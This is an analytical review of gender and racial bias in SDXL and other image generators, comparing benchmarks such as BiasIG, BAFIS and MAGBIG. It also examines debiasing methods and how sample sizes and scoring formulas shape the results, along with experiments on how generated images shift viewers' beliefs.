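When a prompt specifies the race and gender of both people in a couple, a model that draws them wrong has failed to follow the prompt, not filled in a detail the user left open. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked eight models for "one East Asian husband with one White wife" in *BIGbench*, the earlier version of the BiasIG benchmark. All eight failed: SDXL, its faster versions SDXL Turbo, SDXL Lightning and LCM-SDXL, and Stable Diffusion 1.5, PixArt-Σ, Playground 2.5 and Stable Cascade. The models could mostly draw a White husband with an East Asian wife.

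The researchers generated eight images per prompt and illustrated the failure with sample pictures rather than counts. Even if none of a model's eight images was correct, its true success rate could be as high as 30%. But eight models failing in the same direction is much stronger evidence than one model failing, even though four of the eight are closely related.

Luo and colleagues argue that this result shows discrimination because the two kinds of couple are about equally common in the United States. The Pew Research Center report they cite does not support that claim. It found that 36% of Asian women who married in 2015 had a spouse of another race or ethnicity, compared with 21% of Asian men. Training images may therefore show one pairing less often, which could help explain the failure but would not excuse it, because the prompt specified exactly what to draw.

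Success with the reverse pairing may also be less impressive than it seems. A model that draws a White man with an East Asian woman whenever a prompt mentions both races and a married couple will get one prompt right and the other wrong without matching either race to either person. Counting how often each of the four possible combinations of race and gender appears for both prompts would show whether this is happening.

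Asking for two people in one image can also bring out stereotypes about work. In *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant*, Wan and Chang (2024) prompted for one person in a stereotypically male job beside another in a stereotypically female job. Their results are for OpenAI's DALL·E 3, because Stable Diffusion 2 failed to draw most of the pairs. For stereotypically male jobs, the share of men rose from 35% when the person appeared alone to 75% in a pair.

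An audit of single portraits would have missed this, and it could miss the same thing in SDXL. Luo and colleagues tested SDXL on six hierarchical relationships, but their main results combine all social relations into one score, so they do not show who SDXL draws as the manager and who as the assistant.

### Asking for diversity

Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, tested whether users can correct an imbalance by asking for diversity in the prompt. They gave five models a plain prompt for each of five occupations, such as "A CEO in an office", and a second version with explicit diversity instructions. Each model made 10 images per prompt, about 500 in all. At least two people labelled each image as female or male and as Asian, Black or White. The race percentages exclude images with any other label.

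These are the results for SDXL Turbo, with the race columns in the order Asian/Black/White:

| Occupation | Race before (%) | Race after (%) | Women before (%) | Women after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 0/0/100 | 50/50/0 | 0 | 60 |
| Nurse | 0/0/100 | 0/100/0 | 100 | 100 |
| Software engineer | 20/50/30 | 0/100/0 | 0 | 30 |
| Teacher | 0/0/100 | 100/0/0 | 100 | 100 |
| Athlete | 0/100/0 | 0/100/0 | 0 | 100 |

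The average share of White people fell from 66% to zero, and the average share of women rose from 40% to 78%. Raza and colleagues call such swings overcorrection. Yet the pictures for a given job hardly became more racially varied. Four of the five occupations showed a single race before the instructions, and four did afterwards. For the most part, SDXL Turbo replaced one uniform group with another. (The study's text describes the model's software engineers as often mainly White, but half of them were Black even with the plain prompt.)

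Each percentage is rough because it is based on only 10 images. A group that never appears among 10 images could still have a true share of about 25%. The absence of White people from all five sets is harder to attribute to chance.

A likely reason for the uniformity is that the model generates each image separately, without access to the other nine, so it cannot make the set diverse. An instruction to show diversity can only influence the person in the current picture, and it may have nearly the same effect every time.

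The other models responded differently. Grok-2 Image went from no women to only women among CEOs and software engineers, and it drew fewer White people in every occupation. In FLUX.1-dev's images, the share of women among CEOs fell from 56% to 33%. Wan and Chang found a milder overshoot in DALL·E 3 when they added to prompts for two people that anyone could hold either job regardless of gender. For pairs that differed in power, such as a manager and an assistant, the share of people who matched the stereotype fell from 59% to 44%.

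### Choosing race and gender at random

A more reliable way to balance a set is to choose a race and gender for each picture before generating it. AlDahoul and colleagues built two systems that do this, one by altering SDXL and the other by altering the prompt.

SDXL-Inc, the altered model, has 12 sets of additional weights, one for each combination of six races and two genders. To make the set for Black women, for example, the researchers did the following:

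1. They used the original SDXL to generate pictures of Black women in 21 occupations, naming the race and gender in the prompt.

2. They paired each picture with a prompt that named only the occupation.

3. They trained SDXL on these pairs with low-rank adaptation, a technique that adds a small number of trainable parameters to a model.

With these weights, SDXL draws a Black woman when the prompt is only "a doctor". For each new image, SDXL-Inc picks one of the 12 sets of weights at random, with probabilities that match the demographic mix the user wants.

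The other system uses GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, to revise the user's prompt before it reaches an unmodified SDXL. GPT-4 checks whether the prompt mentions an occupation, identifies who is doing the job, and checks whether the prompt specifies a race or nationality and whether it specifies a gender. The system then adds a random race, gender or both, only where the user left them unspecified.

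| Share of images (%) | Original SDXL | SDXL-Inc | GPT-4 rewriter | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women among doctors | 4.9 | 50.4 | 50.0 | 50 |
| Women among nurses | 99.3 | 52.2 | 49.8 | 50 |
| Black people among security guards | 87.5 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 16.7 |
| Asian people among sushi chefs | 91.7 | 16.9 | 17.5 | 16.7 |
| Latinx people, average of 25 jobs | 4.8 | 9.3 | 12.2 | 16.7 |

Both systems nearly eliminate the gender imbalance. In the 25 occupations tested with both, women make up 48.6% to 52.2% of SDXL-Inc's images and 49.1% to 50.8% of the rewriter's. Because both systems set gender along with race, they also avoid the side effect seen with the tennis players. Neither reaches the target for Latinx people, but the size of the shortfall is uncertain because the classifier has difficulty identifying that group.

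The rewriter does slightly better on these figures, and it keeps any race or gender the user specifies. But it needs a call to GPT-4 for every prompt, and its instructions cover only occupations unless someone rewrites them. SDXL-Inc also works for prompts outside its training, including the 11 occupations that AlDahoul and colleagues held back for testing, but it becomes less accurate as prompts get more unusual. The classifier's label matched the intended race in 87% of its pictures of someone in front of the Eiffel Tower, 77% of a trainer with a pet tiger and 60% of someone with green hair and glasses. Over five such prompts, SDXL-Inc averaged 76%, compared with 50% for ITI-GEN, an earlier method that adds learned tokens to the prompt.

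### Other languages

The largest test of prompts in other languages does not include SDXL. Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues (2024) present MAGBIG in *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes*. This benchmark has 3,630 prompts in nine languages, covering 150 occupations and 20 adjectives. They generated 100 images per prompt with MultiFusion, AltDiffusion, MuLan, CogView4 and Lumina 2, and scored each model by how far its gender shares were from 50% on average.

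All five models showed substantial gender bias in every language they properly supported. The amount varied by language, but the differences did not correspond to grammatical gender. Switching MultiFusion from French to Spanish, for instance, increased the bias considerably, although both languages have masculine and feminine nouns.

Friedrich and colleagues also replaced job titles with descriptions that avoid gendered nouns, such as "a person who manages finances for others as a profession" for an accountant. On average, the descriptions reduced the bias but did not remove it, and the pictures matched the occupation less well. MultiFusion typically needed 122 attempts to produce 100 visible faces from descriptions, compared with 109 from job titles. Explicitly feminine job titles almost always produced pictures of women.

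Bias scores were lowest in languages a model had not been trained on, where the pictures often had little to do with the prompt. A stereotype about accountants cannot show up in the pictures if the word for "accountant" has no effect on them. A low score for SDXL in a language other than English can therefore indicate fairness only if the pictures show the requested job.

The benchmark's chance baseline is also too high. Friedrich and colleagues describe it as a coin flip for each of 100 images, but they simulate it with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points instead of the correct 5. An unbiased model would score about 4 points, not 8, so the models they tested are further from chance than the published comparison suggests.

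### How many images, and how many wordings

If $p$ is the true share of women for a prompt and an audit generates $n$ images, the standard error of the measured share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

In about 95% of samples, the observed share falls within two standard errors of the true share. The table applies this to three sample sizes used in audits of SDXL. The last column gives the probability, $0.95^n$, that a sample of $n$ images contains no women when their true share is 5%.

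| Images | Margin if half show women (points) | Chance of no women if 5% show women |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | ±35 | 66% |
| 50 | ±14 | 8% |
| 10,000 | ±1 | Practically zero |

Luo and colleagues generated only eight images per prompt, and they report that using a single image changed their bias scores by less than 1%. That is believable for a score averaged over thousands of prompts, where random errors largely cancel out, but it does not make the result for any one prompt reliable.

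Increasing the number of images does nothing about the choice of wording. Suppose the true share varies between reasonable wordings with a standard deviation of $\tau$, and an audit divides $N$ images equally among $m$ wordings. The standard error for the average over all such wordings is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{m} + \frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

The estimate from Gupta and Brown's data suggests a $\tau$ of about 8 points. For an evenly split job, that gives these results:

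| Wordings | Images in total | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 100 | 6.1 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 1.9 |

A hundred images spread over five wordings give a better estimate than 10,000 images from one. AlDahoul and colleagues' figures are therefore very precise for their headshot template and much less certain for "a doctor" in general. This assumes that the wordings are a fair sample of what people type, so five variations on a studio headshot would improve the estimate much less.

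## How SDXL compares with its faster versions and other open-weight models

A comparison between models is fair only if every model gets the same prompts and all the images are labelled by the same method. BiasIG is the broadest such comparison that includes SDXL. Luo and colleagues ran its 47,040 prompts through eight open-weight models and generated eight images per prompt, or about 376,000 per model.

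Three of the eight are distilled models, which are trained to produce images like SDXL's in far fewer steps: SDXL Turbo from Stability AI, SDXL Lightning from ByteDance, and LCM-SDXL from academic researchers. The others are SDXL, Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stability AI's later Stable Cascade, and, from other developers, Playground 2.5 and PixArt-Σ.

BiasIG's prompts cover 179 occupations, 12 pairs of opposite traits such as "rich" and "poor", and 11 social relations. About a tenth are neutral, and the rest name one of two sexes, four races or three age groups. Every prompt also includes a description, written by GPT-4o, of the surroundings and of the person's expression, manner or clothing. These details make the images more varied, but clothing can hint at gender, so even a neutral prompt can contain cues that a plain prompt like "a nurse" leaves out.

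### The three BiasIG scores

The implicit score uses the neutral prompts. For each prompt and each attribute (sex, race or age), it compares the list of shares in the images, $\mathbf{p}$, with the list in the reference distribution, $\mathbf{q}$:

$$S = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mathbf{p} \cdot \mathbf{q}}{\|\mathbf{p}\|\,\|\mathbf{q}\|} + 1\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity between the two lists. The model's score is the weighted average of this similarity over all prompts and attributes, multiplied by 100, and a higher score means less bias. The reference is the American workforce for sex and age in occupations, and the world population for most other comparisons.

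The explicit score uses the other prompts and is simply the percentage of images that match the sex, race or age in the prompt.

The manifestation factor, $\eta$, is the benchmark's measure of whether a model's bias is mostly a fixed default or mostly associations. For one group and one pair of opposite prompts, let $a$ and $b$ be the group's shares in the images for the favourable and unfavourable prompt, and $a'$ and $b'$ the real shares. The size of the error is

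$$\alpha = k\left[(a - a')^2 + (b - b')^2\right]$$

where $k$ is a weight. The factor starts at 0.5, rises by $\alpha$ if the two errors go in opposite directions and falls by $\alpha$ if they go in the same direction. The table gives all three scores out of 100, with the explicit scores from BIGbench, the benchmark's earlier version.

| Model | Implicit | Explicit | Manifestation factor |
|---|---|---|---|
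| SDXL | 89.3 | 92.5 | 62.5 |
| Stable Cascade | 88.9 | 87.3 | 65.2 |
| SDXL Turbo | 87.8 | 89.0 | 62.6 |
| LCM-SDXL | 86.9 | 88.9 | 62.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 86.6 | 87.9 | 64.0 |
| SDXL Lightning | 85.8 | 87.3 | 65.7 |
| Playground 2.5 | 84.8 | 92.3 | 65.4 |
| PixArt-Σ | 82.4 | 95.7 | 64.9 |

SDXL has the best implicit score and the second-best explicit score. PixArt-Σ has the best explicit score but the worst implicit score, so a model can follow demographic instructions well and still produce a very skewed mix when the prompt doesn't specify demographics. Playground 2.5 has the same network design as SDXL but scores 4.5 points lower on the implicit measure. Its developers trained it separately, so training must matter as well as design.

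All eight manifestation factors lie within about three points of each other. Luo and colleagues interpret values above 50 as a tendency towards discrimination. When three bias-reduction methods lowered the factor for Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 64.0 to between 55.9 and 58.3, they concluded that this tendency had weakened. A simpler possible explanation is that the errors became smaller. If a method halved every error without changing its direction, each $\alpha$ would shrink to a quarter, and the factor would fall from 64.0 to 53.5. A value near 50 can therefore mean that the two kinds of bias cancel out or that both are small.

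### What a score of 89 means

SDXL's 89.3 looks like a high mark, and it seems to contradict the counts by AlDahoul and colleagues, in which most occupations are nearly all male or all female. The formula explains most of the contradiction. Shares cannot be negative, so the cosine cannot fall below 0 and the score cannot fall below 50. In practice even very one-sided images stay far above that. If the reference is an equal split between men and women, a model that draws only men scores

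$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1 \times 0.5 + 0 \times 0.5}{1 \times \sqrt{0.5}} + 1\right) \approx 0.854$$

or 85.4 out of 100. Other splits score as follows:

| Men in the images (%) | Score against equal shares |
|---|---|
| 50 | 100 |
| 60 | 99.0 |
| 70 | 96.4 |
| 80 | 92.9 |
| 90 | 89.0 |
| 100 | 85.4 |

A 90-to-10 split is enough to produce a score of 89. The formula gives an average gender score of about 89 across the 32 occupations that AlDahoul and colleagues studied.

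With the workforce as the reference, extreme counts can score even better. These four examples combine SDXL's counts with American figures for 2025:

| Occupation | Women in SDXL's images (%) | Women in the US workforce (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 0.0 | 5.1 | 99.9 |
| Nurse | 99.3 | 87.3 | 99.5 |
| Doctor | 4.9 | 41.7 | 92.1 |
| Accountant | 9.3 | 59.1 | 82.5 |

The score barely drops when a model exaggerates a majority that is already large. For example, leaving out female firefighters altogether lowers the score by a tenth of a point.

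The score also depends on the number of groups. Measured against equal shares, a model that draws only one group scores 85.4 for sex (two groups), 78.9 for age (three) and 75.0 for race (four). Equally one-sided images would therefore score best on sex and worst on race. Luo and colleagues report this same order for most models, so their result is weak evidence that gender bias has nearly been eliminated in recent models.

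Averaged over the three attributes, a model that drew only young White men would score about 80 against equal shares. BiasIG uses a different reference, but 80 is still a more useful bottom of the scale than zero. On a scale from 80 to 100, SDXL is a little less than halfway up and PixArt-Σ is about an eighth of the way. All eight models are skewed on this measure, SDXL the least, and the gaps between them are larger than they look in the raw scores.

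### Whether the faster versions are more biased

Luo and colleagues argue that distillation amplifies bias, because all three distilled versions score below SDXL. SDXL Turbo's implicit score is 1.5 points lower than SDXL's, and its explicit score is 3.5 points lower. The implicit and explicit gaps are 2.5 and 3.6 points for LCM-SDXL, and 3.6 and 5.2 points for SDXL Lightning.

Random variation between images is too small to account for this. BIGbench ran its whole benchmark twice on SDXL Turbo with eight images per prompt, and the two implicit scores differed by only 0.05 points. Both were about 87.2, but the score in the main results is 87.8. Chance cannot easily explain that 0.6-point difference, so something in the set-up probably changed between these two runs and the main results. SDXL's 0.4-point lead over Stable Cascade is smaller than this unexplained difference, so the two are best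 treated as tied. The gaps between SDXL and its distilled versions are larger and all in the same direction.

A gap of a few points can also be substantial. If the score measured only gender, with equal shares as the reference, 89.3 would mean a split of about 89 to 11, SDXL Turbo's score about 93 to 7, and SDXL Lightning's about 99 to 1. The published averages do not show how much of the actual change is in gender, race or age.

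The cause of the drop is less certain. The team's more plausible explanation is that a distilled model learns from the original's output, where some groups are already rare, and may reproduce the common cases better than the rare ones. Their other explanation is that distillation compresses the original's knowledge into a smaller network and loses the rarer cases. That does not fit these three models, which keep SDXL's full-sized network and save time by taking fewer steps.

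The sampling settings could also contribute. Distilled models run in a few steps and usually without the ordinary guidance calculation, so they differ from SDXL in settings as well as weights. The explicit score also counts every mismatch as bias. A faster model that sometimes ignores the word "elderly" and equally often ignores "young" would score worse without favouring either group. Publishing the errors separately for each group would show whether they are one-sided.

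On these prompts, SDXL's faster versions produce a somewhat more skewed mix of people than SDXL and follow demographic instructions less reliably. SDXL Turbo and LCM-SDXL still do slightly better than Stable Diffusion 1.5 on both measures, so a distilled version of SDXL is not necessarily more biased than an older model.

### Rankings that change with the method

*FAIntbench* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2024) was the first version of the benchmark. It tested seven models on 2,654 prompts, with 800 images per prompt, and used CLIP to label the faces. SDXL already had the best implicit score and PixArt-Σ the worst. The three distilled versions scored below SDXL.

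The explicit ranking changed greatly from FAIntbench to BIGbench. PixArt-Σ rose from last place to first, while Stable Cascade fell from second to last. With 800 images per prompt, chance is not a realistic explanation. Between the two versions, the team rewrote the prompts and replaced CLIP with a vision-language model it had fine-tuned. CLIP often mislabelled race and age in the team's own test, so it could easily mark a correct image as wrong. FAIntbench included an adjustment to improve CLIP's labels, but its results still differed by 6.8% on average from those of ten people who relabelled images for 265 prompts. That difference is about as large as the whole range of implicit scores in BiasIG.

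Gupta and Brown, by contrast, tested four generations of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations and found that SDXL drew the most men. It also had the worst stereotype score, which is the average distance from an even split.

| Model | Men (%) | Stereotype score (points) | White (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0 | 28.9 | 56.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3 | 31.5 | 57.1 |
| SDXL | 81.0 | 32.5 | 60.7 |
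| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1 | 29.1 | 62.0 |

Gupta and Brown call this a "deployment gap" because a widely used version is more biased than the versions before and after it. BiasIG, however, ranks SDXL as less biased than Stable Diffusion 1.5. Both results can be right, since BiasIG also covers race, age, traits and social relations, and its score barely penalises an exaggerated majority. Gupta and Brown looked at occupations and measured every imbalance in percentage points.

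The low resolution of the images suits the first two models but not SDXL. But Stable Diffusion 3 Medium also normally makes larger images, and its images showed the fewest men, so image size alone doesn't fully explain SDXL's position. The four-point difference between SDXL and version 1.5 is too large to be due to chance within these 20 jobs, although a different list of jobs could shrink or reverse it.

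Even within this table, the models rank differently depending on the measure. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium has by far the lowest share of men, but its stereotype score is almost the same as version 1.5's. Women are the majority in its images of seven of the ten traditionally female jobs, compared with two to four for the older models, while 98% of its pilots are men. It therefore shows more women overall but divides men and women more sharply by occupation. It also shows slightly less racial variety than SDXL. Wilson and colleagues likewise found less variation in skin tone in SDXL than in its predecessors.

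Studies agree more on the broad pattern than on how the models rank. Hammad and Sowah found that Stable Cascade, which came closest to SDXL in BiasIG, also generated only men for some high-status professions.

### Stable Diffusion 3, Playground and FLUX in BAFIS

Newer open-weight models mostly appear in audits that leave SDXL out. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) tested Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, Playground 2.5, FLUX.1-dev and two commercial generators. Its 1,057 prompts covered 151 occupations in English and German, worded as a job title, a description of the job or a group of workers. Each model made four images per prompt, and FairFace's classifier labelled the faces.

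| Model | White, English prompts (%) | White, German prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 67.7 | 96.7 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 86.8 | 93.8 |
| Playground 2.5 | 91.5 | 88.2 |

The classifier had only four categories (White, Black, Asian and Indian), so it had to put Latinx and Middle Eastern faces into one of them. If SDXL's images from the audit by AlDahoul and colleagues are regrouped in a similar way, at most 69% of the faces would count as White, because about 31% were Black, Asian or Indian. By this rough comparison, SDXL's share of White faces is close to that of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and lower than that of FLUX.1-dev or Playground 2.5. The jobs and prompts differed, so a gap of a few percentage points would not be meaningful, but the gap between SDXL and Playground 2.5 is more than 20 points.

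The jump for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium in German may occur because German text leads the model to generate people associated with Germany, even if the model captures little of the text's meaning.

The models rank differently on gender. For English job titles, Playground 2.5 drew about 70% men and FLUX.1-dev was nearly even. Across all the English prompts, FLUX.1-dev drew slightly more women than men. A model can have an even total and still draw mostly men for some occupations and mostly women for others, so Klassert and colleagues also calculated the average distance from an even split. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium averaged 38 points, and DALL·E 3, the most balanced model, averaged 19.5.

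These distances are too large because each prompt has only four images. Even if a model were equally likely to generate a man or a woman, four single portraits would be about 19 points from an even split on average. DALL·E 3 may therefore be almost perfectly balanced, although it looks biased compared with the researchers' chance baseline of only about 8 points. The group pictures contain more faces, which lowers the chance level somewhat.

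Visitors to a website also voted in 459 contests between pairs of models, choosing the set of pictures that was less biased. The researchers turned the votes into ratings like those of chess players. DALL·E 3 came first, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium third, FLUX.1-dev fourth and Playground 2.5 last. Based on these ratings, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium would be expected to win about 65% of contests against Playground 2.5. FLUX.1-dev gained little from its even gender split, perhaps because voters also considered race and saw mostly White faces.

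### FLUX and Stable Diffusion 1.5 compared by hand

The FLUX models look much less balanced in another study. *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (Porikli and Porikli, 2025) compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Flux-1 on 160 topics, from jobs and emotions to weddings. Each model generated about 50 images per topic, which people then labelled. The high-income roles included doctors, engineers and politicians, and the low-income roles included janitors, waiters and farmers.

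| | Stable Diffusion 1.5, high-income (%) | Stable Diffusion 1.5, low-income (%) | Flux-1, high-income (%) | Flux-1, low-income (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 70 | 43 | 96 | 88 |
| Latino | 3 | 32 | 2 | 8 |
| Men | 94 | 85 | 98 | 80 |
| Older people | 16 | 22 | 52 | 34 |

Whether Flux-1 is more racially biased than Stable Diffusion 1.5 depends on what counts as bias. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the White share is 27 points higher for high-income roles than for low-income ones. In Flux-1 the difference is only 8 points, because nearly everyone is White whatever the role. Flux-1 is therefore less biased if bias means an association between race and income, but more biased if it means unequal shares of racial groups. For gender, Flux-1 has the stronger association, with a difference of 18 points compared with 9.

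Traits follow a similar pattern. Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew women in 61% of its images for positive traits such as "smart" and 9% for negative ones. Flux-1's figures were 32% and 12%. Both models still linked "a terrorist" with Middle Eastern people, at 98% and 67%. (The study's text says over 90% for both models, which does not match its own figures for Flux-1.)

The conflicting results on gender in FLUX probably come largely from the prompts. Klassert and colleagues asked for "the face of" a worker and covered 151 occupations, while Porikli and Porikli used a short list of roles and small images of 512 by 512 pixels. The even split in BAFIS is the less typical result. Girrbach and colleagues tested five models, two versions of FLUX and three of Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, and found that most occupations yielded only images of men. Exceptions included veterinary jobs, with about 90% women.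 Dentists were mostly women in three of the models but not in FLUX-Schnell or Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, so even closely related models can differ on the same job.

### Models with a language model as text encoder

SDXL encodes prompts with two CLIP-type text encoders. Several newer generators instead use a large language model, which also receives a system prompt, a fixed instruction to interpret or enrich the user's prompt. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes bias worse by comparing four such models (SANA 1.5, Qwen-Image, FLUX.2 and OmniGen2) with four that have older encoders.

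The 1,024 prompts have four levels of detail: an occupation alone, an occupation with one demographic word, an occupation with one demographic word and an action, and a long description written by a language model. Each model made ten images per prompt. A vision-language model labelled gender, age, ethnicity and appearance. The score measures how far the groups are from equal shares, on a scale from 0 (all groups equally common) to 1 (only one group).

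The models with language-model encoders had higher average scores at every level of detail. But the researchers' checks with other labelling programs and other age groups give a less tidy order for the six models they cover:

| Model | Encoder | Labels by InternVL3 | Labels by GPT-4o | With different age groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Older type | 0.823 | 0.808 | 0.667 |
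| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Older type | 0.806 | 0.748 | 0.699 |
| FLUX.1-dev | Older type | 0.825 | 0.806 | 0.688 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | Older type | 0.842 | 0.886 | 0.679 |
| SANA 1.5 | Language model | 0.862 | 0.859 | 0.685 |
| Qwen-Image | Language model | 0.867 | 0.897 | 0.728 |

FLUX.1 Kontext scores as more biased than SANA 1.5 when GPT-4o's labels are used. SANA 1.5 scores lower than two of the older-type models when different age groups are used. Only Qwen-Image ranks last every time.

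High scores also result partly from the method, which uses three gender categories. If the target is an equal share for all three, a model that draws half men and half women, with nobody assigned by the program to the third category, scores 0.5 for gender instead of 0, so a score of 0.8 is less extreme than it looks.

The system prompts appear to explain little of the difference, although Park and colleagues attribute it to them. For prompts that name only an occupation, using InternVL3's labels, the older-type models average 0.79 and the two newer ones about 0.85. Deleting the system prompt lowered SANA 1.5 from 0.845 to 0.832 and Qwen-Image from 0.848 to 0.844, which closes at most a quarter of the gap. The newer models also differ in their training data and network design, and either could account for the rest.

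Changing the system prompt works much better than deleting it. The researchers had the built-in language model look for stereotypes that a prompt might trigger and write a new system prompt to avoid them, which lowered the two scores to 0.748 and 0.781. SDXL cannot use this method on its own because its encoders cannot follow instructions. It would need a separate language model in front of it, such as the GPT-4 step that AlDahoul and colleagues added.

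### Objects "for women" and "for men"

Demographic words can also change pictures with no people in them. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on eight kinds of object, including cars, laptops and teddy bears. Each object had one plain prompt and nine that added a group, as in "car for women". Every prompt specified one product and no people. The researchers generated 20 images for each prompt in each model, 8,000 in total, and used GPT-4o to record features such as colour and body type.

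To measure how far a group word shifts a feature, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the plain images, $P$, and the images for the group, $Q$:

$$JS(P, Q) = H\!\left(\frac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(P) + H(Q)}{2}$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of how varied a set is. The result ranges from 0, if both sets have the same mix, to 1, if they have nothing in common, for example if every plain car is silver and every car "for women" is pink. A second score, concentration, ranges from 0, if all values of a feature are equally common, to 1, if all the images for a prompt share the same value. The first column below averages the published shifts over the nine groups.

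| Model | Average shift | Concentration | Images that break the instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image-1 | 0.31 | 0.55 | Negligible |
| Imagen 4 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 22.2 |
| FLUX.2 Pro | 0.27 | 0.51 | Negligible |
| Qwen-Image | 0.24 | 0.63 | Negligible |
| SDXL | 0.22 | 0.40 | 56.4 |

SDXL has the smallest shift and the second-lowest concentration, but Choi and colleagues reject this as evidence that it stereotypes objects less than the other models, because more than half of its images contain people or more than one product. An image with three cars in different colours makes a set look varied by accident. A model that often fails to follow "no people" may also fail to follow "for women", which would leave little chance for a stereotype to appear.

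Some of the measured shift is sampling error. Two random sets of 20 images from the same source would differ by about 0.07 on a feature with five equally common values. Choi and colleagues conclude that SDXL's plain objects most resemble those "for men", but the shift for men (0.190) is too close to the next smallest (0.203) to support that. Recalculating the scores from only the SDXL images that follow the instructions would leave fewer than nine of the 20 images for a typical prompt.

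## What the images do to viewers' beliefs

A skewed set of pictures does more harm if it changes what viewers believe about real people. AlDahoul and colleagues tested whether it does in four preregistered experiments. They recruited US residents whose native language was English through Prolific, a website for paid survey participants. Each participant looked at six pictures, answered questions about the person in each one, and then estimated a percentage.

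Some participants saw stereotyped pictures from SDXL, and others saw varied pictures from the team's altered versions of the model (SDXL-Inc in the first two experiments, SDXL-Div in the last two). Some read that AI had made the pictures, and others read that an artist had. For each question, another 135 people estimated the answer without seeing any pictures. The last two columns compare the participants' estimates with this baseline group's.

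| What percentage of... | Stereotyped set | Varied set | Estimate after stereotyped set | Estimate after varied set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chefs, dietitians or journalists are White? | Six White people | One person of each of six races | No significant change | Lower |
| US accountants, tailors or mathematicians are men? | Six men | Three men, three women | Higher | Lower |
| Middle Eastern men have beards? | Six bearded men | Men with varying facial hair | Higher | Lower |
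| Middle Eastern women wear head coverings? | Six women with head coverings | Three with, three without | Higher | Lower |

The preprint shows the answers as box plots with significance levels and does not state the average shifts in percentage points. The team planned its samples to detect a difference of about half a standard deviation. If every group had 135 people, the smallest difference that would count as significant is about

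$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2}{135}} \approx 0.24 \text{ standard deviations}$$

If people's guesses had a standard deviation of 20 points, that would be about 5 points. The seven significant results could therefore be modest, and the one non-significant result is consistent with a real increase of several points.

People's starting guesses may also explain why the all-White pictures had no clear effect. If someone thinks 70% of chefs are White, an all-White set differs from that guess by 30 percentage points, while a set with one White person in six differs by 53. The varied set may therefore change the guess more.

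### Whether a lower estimate is less biased

AlDahoul and colleagues describe a lower estimate as a reduction in bias. That is a claim about accuracy, so it depends on the true percentage. Let $b$ be the average guess without pictures, $v$ the lower average guess after the varied pictures, and $t$ the true figure. The lower guess is closer to the truth only if

$$t < \frac{b+v}{2}$$

Suppose people guess 70% without pictures and 60% after seeing the varied set. The lower guess is more accurate only if the true figure is below 65%.

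The claim is best supported for gender, because most American accountants and tailors are women. The varied set was half male, so it would tend to lower high guesses of the share of men towards 50%, which is still above the true share in both jobs. People who initially think that most accountants are men would therefore usually end up closer to the truth. The official statistics give no percentage for mathematicians.

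For race, the answer depends on who counts as White. In 2025, White people made up 75.5% of workers, including Hispanic people who identify as White, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent distribution of employed people in nonagricultural industries*. Hispanic people of all races made up 19.9%. If all of them identified as White, 55.6% of workers would be White and not Hispanic, which is the lowest possible share. The experiment treated Latinx as a separate group, so many participants probably took "White" to exclude Hispanic people.

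In the example above, a fall from 70% to 60% would bring the estimate closer to the true figure if that were 55.6%, but further from it if it were 75.5%. Those two possible true figures cover all jobs outside farming, so the shares for chefs, dietitians and journalists may differ. But the varied set represented the workforce poorly, because only 17% of the people in it were White. The result shows that pictures can lower people's estimates, but without the true figures for the three jobs, it doesn't show that the estimates became less biased.

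Answers to the questions about the Middle East are even harder to check. No census records how many men have beards, and the share of women who cover their hair varies widely between countries. Iranian law requires it, for example, while many women in Lebanon leave their hair uncovered. If 70% of women in the region covered their hair and people guessed 65% without seeing the images, any lower guess would be less accurate. A lower estimate may still mean that people see the group as less uniform, which is a reasonable goal but different from correcting a mistake.

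### How typical the pictures were

The researchers chose the sets to be uniform, so the experiments do not measure the effect of SDXL's ordinary output. The difference is larger for race than for gender. If a user generated six pictures at random, the probability that all six would show the stereotyped group is $p^6$, where $p$ is that group's share of SDXL's images for the job:

| Job | Group in the stereotyped set | Share of SDXL's images (%) | Chance that all six match (%) |
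|---|---|---|---|
| Chef | White | 60.8 | 5 |
| Journalist | White | 80.1 | 26 |
| Dietitian | White | 87.5 | 45 |
| Accountant | Men | 90.7 | 56 |
| Mathematician | Men | 95.7 | 77 |
| Tailor | Men | 99.5 | 97 |

Nearly every user would get an all-male set of tailors, but an all-White set of chefs is unusual. Each set for race also contained three women, although women make up only 0.2% of SDXL's chefs. Balancing gender was a sensible way to isolate the effect of race, but it made the pictures less like those the model normally produces.

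The task also differed from ordinary viewing because participants had to state the perceived race of all six people before estimating how many chefs are White. In the other experiments, they described gender, facial hair or head coverings. This drew their attention to the trait in the final question and may have led some to guess what the researchers expected. The baseline group did not do this task, so comparisons with it combine the effect of the pictures with the effect of the questions. The comparison between the stereotyped and varied sets better isolates the effect of the pictures, because both groups did the same task.

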